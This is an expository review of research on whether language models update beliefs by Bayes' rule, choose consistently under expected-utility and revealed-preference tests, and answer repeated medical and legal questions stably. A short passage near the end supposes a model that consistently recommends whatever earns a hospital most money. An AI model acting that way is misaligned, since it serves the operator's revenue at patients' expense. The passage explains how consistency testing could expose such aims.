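Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did not ask models to state probabilities. They read them directly from the models' predictions of the next words. In one example, a text about literature ends with "My favourite author is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. They then add the evidence "I prefer reading social observers" and measure how the odds change. Separately, they measure how probable the model finds this evidence after a text that names each author. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires:

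ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases from ten categories. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families tested. The slope shows how much the models updated relative to how much they should have. A perfect Bayesian would have a coefficient and a slope of 1.

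| Family | Billions of parameters | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose significantly with scores on four of six benchmarks, including the difficult academic tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro. This is some evidence that models with better exam scores also update their beliefs better, but as with the puzzles, both may simply improve with model size.

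The correlation coefficient can overstate how well a model updates, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. The highest slope in the table is 0.48. At that slope, evidence that favours one of two equally likely hypotheses by 29 to 1 would raise a model's confidence in it from 50% to only about 83%, instead of 97%. Even the largest Qwen model moved in the expected direction in only 76% of cases. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain why all the models moved too little. They tested only models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the figures may not hold for the products people use.

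An earlier study, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that GPT-4 followed Bayes' rule no better than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure explains the difference, because a test that counts the size of errors can penalise a model for giving more confident answers.

Models can also revise their beliefs too much. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on problems in which data arrive in steps. The test used the principle that rational people cannot predict which way their own beliefs will change, because if they expected to become more confident, they would already have a reason to be more confident. The models violated this principle by overreacting to new data, and seemed to replace most of their prior belief at the first step.

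A model's beliefs can change even without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Their probabilities drifted over the first few repetitions, although a model's own guess adds no information about the question. A doctor who asks "Are you sure?" several times in one chat may therefore see the model's estimate change for no good reason.

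### When a rule of thumb beats Bayes' rule

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take evidence into account. They measured the "information processing gap", or how far each update departs from Bayes' rule. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. This is compatible with the trend that Imran and colleagues found, since models can become more Bayesian with size and still update differently depending on how someone asks.

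Updates that violated Bayes' rule often did better on the practical task than updates that followed it. Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior only if its input probabilities are correct, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong.

Suppose an illness has a probability of 10%, and a patient has two symptoms that are each ten times as likely with the illness as without it. If the symptoms are independent, together they favour the illness by 100 to 1, and its probability rises to 92%. But if the symptoms always occur together, the second adds no evidence, and the probability is only 53%. A model that wrongly assumes independence but calculates perfectly will give 92%. A model that makes the same assumption but limits how far it revises its estimates might give 60%, which violates Bayes' rule under that assumption but is much closer to the correct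 answer.

Explicit updating has worked better in other studies. *LEAP* (Yufei Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model estimate likelihoods, or how probable the evidence would be under each possible outcome, and combines them into a forecast. Given the same evidence, this method improved most measures of accuracy and calibration. The two results are compatible if models estimate likelihoods well for some questions and badly for others. Agreement with Bayes' rule is therefore a good sign only where there is reason to trust the model's inputs. A benchmark that supplies all the inputs, as ProteinWorld does, cannot test whether a model estimates them well.

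### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model updates its beliefs when no one mentions probability. The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The model isn't told the traveller's preferences and can only infer them from these choices.

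A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with 624 possible travellers, each with a different set of preferences, and treats them all as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out the travellers who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. On new sets of flights, it was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

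The models learned little. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. People doing the same task improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. However, none of them had the special training of today's reasoning models, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how reasoning models would do.

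They then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. Another learned from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations. The hotel and shopping figures are for the final round, and neither task was part of the training.

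| Model and teacher | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
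| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, than from a teacher that is always right. In the first round, nothing in the conversation shows what the traveller likes, so a model trained on the correct answers learns to imitate choices it has no evidence for. The Bayesian Assistant bases its choices on evidence the model has also seen, so the model can learn how the choices depend on that evidence.

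The transfer to shopping is the most impressive result, because the task uses descriptions of real products and its correct Bayesian solution is hard to write down. The Bayesian teacher's advantage was smaller there than on hotels, and models trained directly on shopping data did better than those that transferred to it.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. The untrained models started well, probably by guessing common preferences such as low prices, but only the trained models improved from round to round. Accuracy was lower than with simulated travellers, since people often chose flights that didn't fit their own stated preferences. This reduced the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy more than that of the models trained to imitate it, which ended up more accurate than the Assistant.

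A model could learn to copy the Bayesian Assistant's choices without having anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such beliefs inside the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. They built simple decoders that estimate the model's beliefs about the traveller's preferences from its internal activity. The decoders worked for both versions, and the beliefs decoded from the version with the Bayesian teacher were closer to the correct ones.

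To test whether the model used these beliefs, researchers altered its internal activity to resemble that of a model convinced of a particular preference, such as a liking for short flights. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change when the new belief calls for a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The version trained with the Bayesian teacher scored 0.77, while the version trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance.

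Tsvilodub and colleagues also put the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the version with the Bayesian teacher, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs almost fully. For the other version, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that the model contained useful information that it did not use. They conclude that even the better version is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because its beliefs are inaccurate and only partly control its choices.

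### Training for consistency without a teacher

Bayesian teaching requires a correct Bayesian model for the language model to imitate, and nobody has one for most medical or legal questions. Andrews proposes a training signal that doesn't require one. Developers would penalise a model according to the guaranteed profit that could be made from its answers, the same measure used in the stock-market test. They could generate as many practice problems as they liked, because the calculation requires no expert labels.

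Some evidence suggests that training can make models' beliefs more consistent. Betz and Richardson found in 2023 that small models with inconsistent beliefs gradually became coherent when trained on texts they had generated themselves. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) more recently trained models on a measure of self-consistency, which made the models' beliefs less likely to drift over repeated answers.

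Dragonevskiy's experiments showed that such a penalty can also make a model more coherent but less accurate, and Andrews intends it to supplement other training. Bayesian teaching carries less of this risk because its examples show how beliefs should respond to evidence as well as how they should be consistent with each other.

### Applying Bayes' rule unasked

Filbry and colleagues' results show that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies the numbers and asks for a posterior. Such a model would probably give the correct answer of 3% to the screening-test question. But a doctor who pastes in a patient's notes usually gives no prior or likelihoods, and may ask only what to do next. The model must then recognise that the problem involves probabilities, supply reasonable ones, combine them correctly and base its advice on the result.

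Models can fail at the last of these steps even when they manage the others. *BayesBench* (Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. The larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind the evidence, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate how much a traveller cared about each feature, and found that the best flight calculated from those ratings was generally better than the one the models recommended.

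The beliefs a model reports may also differ from the ones that guide its decisions. Freedman and Toni (2026) found in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that models chose as if they had definite priorities but had only a limited ability to say which features drove their decisions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs in the early rounds of a game, and their updating got worse as the interaction went on. Doctors tend to add information gradually over a long conversation, so a test with a single update may overstate how well a model would do for them.

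These studies suggest that a model that can calculate a posterior may not update that way in ordinary answers. They are weaker evidence that the best current systems fail to do so, because most of the models tested were small or old. Qiu and colleagues' flight task tests unprompted updating most directly, but these studies did not try it on the leading reasoning models. The transfer from flights to shopping also suggests that models can learn to update well by default, at least when developers train them to.

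Until someone runs that test, a doctor can ask the model to state its prior and likelihoods and calculate the posterior with code. Chen and colleagues' results suggest the answer may be less accurate than the model's first impression, but the doctor can see the numbers used to calculate it. If the model has treated two related symptoms as independent, the doctor can spot the mistake far more easily in a list of likelihoods than in a single figure of 92%.

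## Tests of whether choices fit one set of preferences

A doctor who knows the right probability of a blood clot still has to decide whether to treat the patient. That depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to treat someone who has none, and no exam has an official answer to that. Researchers therefore check models' choices for contradictions, as they do with probabilities. No single set of preferences can explain choices that contradict one another.

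### The four axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns of choice are compatible with maximising expected utility. Their theory compares lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single probability of 1. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, set out the four axioms as follows, where L ≽ M means that L is at least as good as M, L ≻ M that it is better, and L ~ M that the two are equally good:

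| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both | A patient prefers surgery to tablets, prefers tablets to surgery, or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Someone who prefers surgery to tablets, and tablets to waiting, prefers surgery to waiting |
| Continuity | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ~ αL + (1 − α)N for some α between 0 and 1 | Some chance of $30, with $10 otherwise, is exactly as good as a sure $20 |
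| Independence | L ≽ M exactly when αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N, for any α above 0 | Someone who prefers $30 to $20 also prefers a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both pay $10 otherwise |

The expression αL + (1 − α)N stands for getting lottery L with probability α and lottery N otherwise.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us find these numbers. For example, we can set the utility of full recovery to 1 and the utility of death to 0. If a patient finds life with chronic pain exactly as good as an operation that cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, then life with chronic pain has a utility of 0.9 for that patient.

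The best-known argument for transitivity, which underlies Goldstein's example, is that someone with cyclical preferences will pay for a series of swaps that returns them to where they started. If the owner of painting A prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and pays a dealer $1 for each swap, then after three swaps the owner has A again and has lost $3. This is called a money pump. It shows that cyclical preferences can lead to a sure loss, as a Dutch book does for incoherent probabilities.

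An owner who sees the whole series coming can refuse the first swap, so the argument works best against someone who considers each offer separately, as a model does when it receives each offer in a new chat. A cycle would do a different kind of harm in a hospital. If a model recommends drug B over A, C over B, and A over C, the patient's treatment depends on which two drugs the doctor asked about.

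### What written reasoning improves

Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms, mostly on small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. To test completeness, they asked models to choose between two options, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options. A model failed if its choice depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable. To test transitivity, they asked about all three pairs in a set of three options. One set contained telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death.

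In the continuity test, models chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with some probability and $10 otherwise. The probability of $30 rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and a consistent model should switch from the sure amount to the gamble only once. The independence test checked whether mixing the same third lottery into both options reversed a model's choice.

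In every model family where the two could be compared, models that wrote out their reasoning complied with the axioms more often than models that answered without doing so. Tak and colleagues consider the models without written reasoning too inconsistent for economic experiments on them to have a sound basis.

Part of the improvement probably comes from better arithmetic. The prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. In the example above, the gamble pays on average $10 plus $20 times the probability of winning the larger prize, so it beats the sure $20 once that probability exceeds 50%. A model that can calculate this will pass, whether or not its preferences are consistent without that instruction.

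The other two tests often did not specify a goal, but a model can pass them without preferring anything. A model that answered "Indifferent" to every question would satisfy completeness and transitivity but be useless as an adviser. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

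In separate experiments with no instruction to maximise money, the smaller Qwen3-4B still took gambles almost exactly when their average payoff exceeded the sure amount. But its buying and selling prices were badly inconsistent, even when it wrote out its reasoning. For everyday objects such as a plain mug, the lowest price it would accept averaged $5.17, and the highest price it would pay averaged $7.89. People usually show the opposite pattern, asking more for something they own than they would pay for it, so they miss some good trades. The model's pattern is worse, because a trader could repeatedly buy the objects from it at $5.17 and sell them back at $7.89. All the models tested had this reversed gap. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may teach models to ask a fair price instead of the best one for themselves.

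Most of the models also strongly preferred known odds. When drawing a red ball won a prize, they nearly always chose to draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls rather than one with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. This choice is consistent with expected utility theory, since a model might believe that the second urn contains fewer red balls. Also choosing the first urn when black won the prize would violate the theory. Andrews notes that some people would want a system to be cautious about unknown odds, even though such caution violates the standard theory.

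### The budget test

Economists use another test that doesn't require stated probabilities or instructions about what to want. They give someone a budget, offer goods at prices that change each round, and check whether the purchases fit a single set of preferences.

Suppose a shopper has $12 in each of two rounds:

| Round | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other round's purchase |
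|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 5 coffee | $9 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 tea, 2 coffee | $9 |

In each round, the shopper could have bought the other basket and kept $3. The round 1 choice therefore reveals a preference for the first basket over the second, and the round 2 choice reveals the opposite. If the shopper always prefers more of either good, no set of preferences fits both choices. A trader could also profit by buying each basket for $9 in the round when it is cheaper and selling it to the shopper for $12 in the other round.

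The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If a buyer's purchases reveal, directly or through a chain of other choices, that basket x is at least as good as basket y, then in the round when the buyer chose y, x must have cost at least as much as the buyer spent. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with each good explains them all.

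The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how closely purchases satisfy the rule, with a score of 1 meaning full consistency. A basket counts as a rejected alternative only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected basket cost 9/12 of the budget, so the index is 0.75.

A buyer can score 1 and still violate GARP. If one of the rejected baskets had cost exactly $12, any reduction in *e*, however small, would have removed the contradiction. Andrews proves that researchers can avoid this problem by drawing prices at random, as long as the buyer spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget.

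In 2023, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong gave this test to GPT-3.5, with choices about risk, food, the timing of payments and sharing money. According to Andrews, the model's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The same model did poorly on many of the reasoning puzzles described earlier.

Simple spending rules can produce a high index, though. A buyer who always spends half the budget on each good satisfies GARP perfectly, and so does one who spends it all on the cheaper good. The experiment also offered only two goods at a time, so any inconsistency had to involve two choices that conflicted directly. With three or more goods, choices can also form a longer inconsistent cycle in which no two conflict. Andrews accepts that the experiment could detect the violations it was looking for, but expects richer tests to find more.

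A buyer whose beliefs keep changing can also pass the budget test. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on tickets that pay $10 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $10 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets cost $1, it buys 5 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. Buying more of the more expensive ticket makes sense only if the model thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather (assuming an extra dollar doesn't become worth more as the buyer gets richer). When both tickets cost $1, it buys 5 rain tickets and 7 dry ones, which makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain.

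These purchases satisfy GARP because the second purchase was too expensive in the first round, but no single probability of rain explains both. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito worked out an exact test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function fit all the choices. We would most like to know this about a model that advises doctors, but Andrews wrote in August 2026 that apparently no one had run a test of this kind on a language model.

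### Whether an expert role makes choices less consistent

Many users begin a prompt with a phrase such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, tested whether such roles affect the budget test. He gave o1-mini a basic role, a biotechnology expert's role or an economist's role, and ran each one 100 times, with 25 rounds per run. He compared the results with figures for people and GPT-3.5 that he took from the 2023 experiment:

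| Buyer | GARP violations | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0.960 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 0.873 |
| o1-mini, basic role | 99 | 0.916 |
| o1-mini, basic role (new version) | 70 | 0.850 |
| o1-mini, biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| o1-mini, economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality. The drop in the index is large, but the number of violations doesn't show the same effect. The first basic version had 99 violations, more than the biotechnology expert and one fewer than the economist.

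Some of the index figures are also hard to believe. If the counts refer to runs with at least one violation, 97 of the 100 GPT-3.5 runs had none and scored 1, so the average could not be below 0.97. The table gives 0.873, and Andrews reports more than 0.997 for the same experiment. For the biotechnology expert, the 12 runs without a violation would contribute 0.12 to the average, so the other 88 would have to average below 0.01. A buyer can score that low only if relative prices change enormously between rounds. An error in recording or scoring the answers seems more likely than a role that made the model's choices so inconsistent.

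Someone who always gives safety a heavy weight can be perfectly consistent and score 1 on the index, which falls only when that weight changes from one choice to the next. Wen suggests that a biotechnology expert cares so much about safety that it neglects economic efficiency, but this alone would not explain a lower score, since a role might just as well make the weight on safety more stable.

A role can change what a model chooses. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble, even those with a higher average payoff than the sure amount. Always refusing is extremely cautious but consistent, and the model's compliance with the axioms fell only modestly.

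A role can even make choices more rational. Bini and colleagues told models from 2024 or earlier to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, and the models' answers became modestly more rational on questions about both beliefs and preferences. One preference question had two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. Adding other useful information to the role did not reduce such biases.

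The investor prompt includes the norm that the model should follow, while a job title such as "economist" does not. This may explain why one role helped and another seemed to do harm, though the faults in Wen's figures are enough to explain the conflicting results.

### Whether an expert role makes answers more accurate

Users might accept some inconsistency if expert roles made answers much more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without information about which prompt had produced them. For the last row of the table, a program picked the most suitable of 38 detailed roles for each question.

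| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| General expert in the field | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Role matched to the question | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

The roles made the answers seem more expert and less clear, but not more accurate. The matched roles also made the answers longer, which may have raised the depth scores, since AI judges tend to favour long answers. On medical questions, the matched role slightly raised the average score across six qualities, from 4.394 to 4.457. Xiao and colleagues think this is because people who ask for medical advice benefit from caution and structure.

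Results are similar on tests with an answer key. *FOCUS* (Wang, Zhang and Chu, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with and without an expert role in the prompt. The expert role lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4% on professional medicine questions and from 50.7% to 48.6% on stock predictions. Across eight legal tasks, it raised accuracy slightly on three, lowered it on four and left it unchanged on one.

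UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3 trained on medical material, scored 84.2% on the same medical questions, ten points more than the general version. Another medical model, BioMistral, scored only 55.1%. Wen's experiment could not have shown how such training affects a model's choices, because a job title in a prompt adds no medical knowledge. Testing this would require giving the same model a budget test before and after medical training.

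Both accuracy studies used models that are weak by late-2026 standards, so a role may affect the leading systems differently. A hospital that wants its model to answer as a cardiologist can check whether the role changes accuracy by running its own test questions with and without it.

### Whether larger models have more coherent values

A model that chooses consistently between gambles or groceries might still have inconsistent values. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, on subjects from politics to the treatment of animals. They reported that the choices were largely transitive and fitted a utility function, and that larger, more capable models were more coherent. They interpreted this as values emerging as models grow.

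Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, because real values should also predict choices about new cases. Suppose a model prefers a drug that relieves a disease to a new library, and a drug that cures the disease to the one that relieves it. It should then prefer the cure to the library. If it picks the library instead, its preferences form a cycle.

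To test this, Ajavi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn outcomes from the earlier list into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. Each model compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed half the time. A ladder passed against a given statement if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows the percentage of the 3,000 combinations that passed:

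| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. The effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and a small model may get some of its coherence that way. Written reasoning improved coherence in every model in the table except GLM-4.5.

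When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. The contradictions appeared when a comparison included an unrelated statement. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a separate response that is sensitive to its wording, which would make the individual choices decisive but inconsistent with one another.

The pass rates understate the models' coherence. A ladder has six steps, and a fall at any one of them fails the whole ladder, even if the model changed only one answer in 20. If falls were independent and equally likely at each step, the average pass rate of 59.5% would mean a fall at only about 8% of steps. For about 95% of ladders, a version's place on the ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models' preferences therefore generally rose along the ladder, with some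 reversals between neighboring steps.

The test can also make a model look better than it is, because a flat result counts as a pass. If a model prefers a statement to all seven versions every time, its choices stay flat. This preference may be reasonable, but it does not show that the model is sensitive to the differences between the versions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed 80.1% of the time, but its choices showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58.0% of cases. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, the least coherent commercial configuration, showed such a trend in 86.1%. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects how often a model's choices changed at all.

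Pass rates varied widely by subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajavi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people who wrote their training text. If so, models might also choose inconsistently in medical decisions where patients' values differ, such as those about end-of-life care, though this study did not test medical choices.

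### Consistent choices with bad aims

A model can have consistent preferences and still serve patients badly. For example, a model that always recommended whichever treatment earned the hospital the most money could compare any two treatments, and its preferences would never form a cycle. It would get a perfect score on a budget test and would not lose money to a money pump.

Andrews proposes training models on such tests, but he stresses that a model could pass them with terrible probabilities and utilities, because the axioms require only that some probabilities and utilities explain its choices. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. A penalty for inconsistency would not correct those goals, and it might make a model pursue them more reliably.

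Consistency makes bad aims easier to find. When a model's choices fit a utility function, researchers can estimate that function and compare it with what patients want. Yamin and colleagues have estimated utility functions from models' choices in diagnostic tasks, and have studied how to steer models towards a user's own objectives. If a model consistently favoured treatments that bring in more revenue, a hospital could soon detect this by offering it pairs of treatments that differ in revenue and benefit to the patient. If the model instead preferred treatment A to B, B to C, and C to A, the hospital would find no single aim to inspect.

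## Professional questions asked again or altered

Suppose an exam question describes a patient with a throat infection, and the right answer is penicillin. A good candidate who sees the question again a week later should give the same answer, even if the patient's name has changed from Anna to Maria. But if the new version adds that she is allergic to penicillin, the answer should change. Researchers have tested language models by repeating questions word for word, by changing details that should not affect the answer, and by changing details that should.

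Each design detects a different fault. A model that has memorised penicillin as the treatment for a throat infection will do well when a test repeats the question or changes the patient's name, but it will also prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A model that picks its words partly at random may handle the allergy correctly and still contradict itself when asked again. Repeating a question can also reveal an error without an answer key, because at most one of two conflicting answers to an exam question can be right.

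### Twelve answers to each question

*The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all now old, on bar exam questions and the same four kinds of puzzle as in the group's correlational study. Each model answered every question twice in each of six trials over 30 days, for a total of twelve answers per question. The flawed answer key to the stereotype puzzle matters less here, because the consistency scores compare a model's answers only with one another.

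One of the puzzles was the earlier screening problem, to which the correct answer is about 3%. These are the answers from two attempts:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 26% |
| Claude | 10% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 85% | 5% |
| Gemini | 14% | 10% |
| Mistral | 73% | 60% |

All twelve estimates are too high. GPT-4 barely changed its answer, but that answer was about eight times the correct one, so a doctor who asked twice as a check would have become more confident in a wrong number. Llama 3.2 went from 85%, the classic error, to a figure fairly close to the correct answer.

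One of Alsagheer and colleagues' two measures of stability is a test-retest consistency score, the share of answers that are identical when a question is repeated. GPT-4 scored 1.00 on some legal questions but 0.50 on base-rate puzzles. Requiring an exact match is a crude standard for numerical answers, because it counts a change from 25% to 26% as a failure, just like a change from 85% to 5%.

The other measure, the intraclass correlation, normally compares how much answers vary between questions with how much they vary when the same question is repeated. It equals 1 if answers differ between questions but never change on repetition. GPT-4 scored 0.42 across the full set of legal questions. Alsagheer and colleagues interpret the difference between this score and the 1.00 as a failure to generalise from one legal question to another. A simpler explanation is that the 1.00 covers only certain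 questions and that GPT-4 changed its answers to others.

GPT-4 gave opposite answers to a question about evidence on different attempts. In the question, the police suspect a factory foreman of murder and ask his aunt where they could find firearms. She fetches a pistol from the bedroom, tests link it to the crime, and a grand jury indicts him. The model had to decide whether he can have the indictment thrown out. On one attempt, it chose the official answer, no, on the grounds that a private citizen obtained the pistol. On another, it chose yes, on the grounds that the aunt had acted as an agent of the police. A lawyer who read only one of these explanations would have had no sign that the model might give the opposite answer.

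### How sampling settings produce variation

Alsagheer and colleagues list random sampling and unannounced updates to the models among the possible causes of such reversals. They used the default settings over a month, so their data cannot separate the two. Sampling is the easier one to explain. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw of each word favours the likeliest ones. If pᵢ is the probability of word i at temperature 1, then at temperature T:

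probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model has written "The best next step is to" and gives "operate" a probability of 60% and "wait" 40%. At temperature 1, it will write "operate" in about six chats out of ten. The probability of "operate" rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 84% at 0.25. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so every chat should recommend an operation. Two other common settings limit which words the model can pick from. "Top-k" keeps only the k most likely words, and "top-p" keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

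A low temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable but doesn't make the model more confident in them. At temperature 0, a model that assigns "operate" a probability of 51% will write it every time, and so will one that assigns it 99%. But a trivial change of wording might lower the 51% to 49% and reverse the advice in every chat. A hospital that tests a model only at temperature 0 could therefore mistake a fragile answer for a stable one. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 would show how close the decision was.

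### Appeals that divided the judges

Models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models each of 500 questions 20 times at this setting. They took the questions from US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names to make the original decision harder to recall. The models reasoned step by step and then said which party should win. A question counted as unstable if a model chose each party at least once.

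| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers also gave 50 of the questions to o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%.

This definition of instability is strict, since one different answer in 20 is enough to make a question unstable. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had nearly unanimous answers. A model with a 5% chance of choosing the less usual party will do so at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time, but at least once in two attempts only about 10% of the time. Percentages from studies with different numbers of repetitions are therefore hard to compare.

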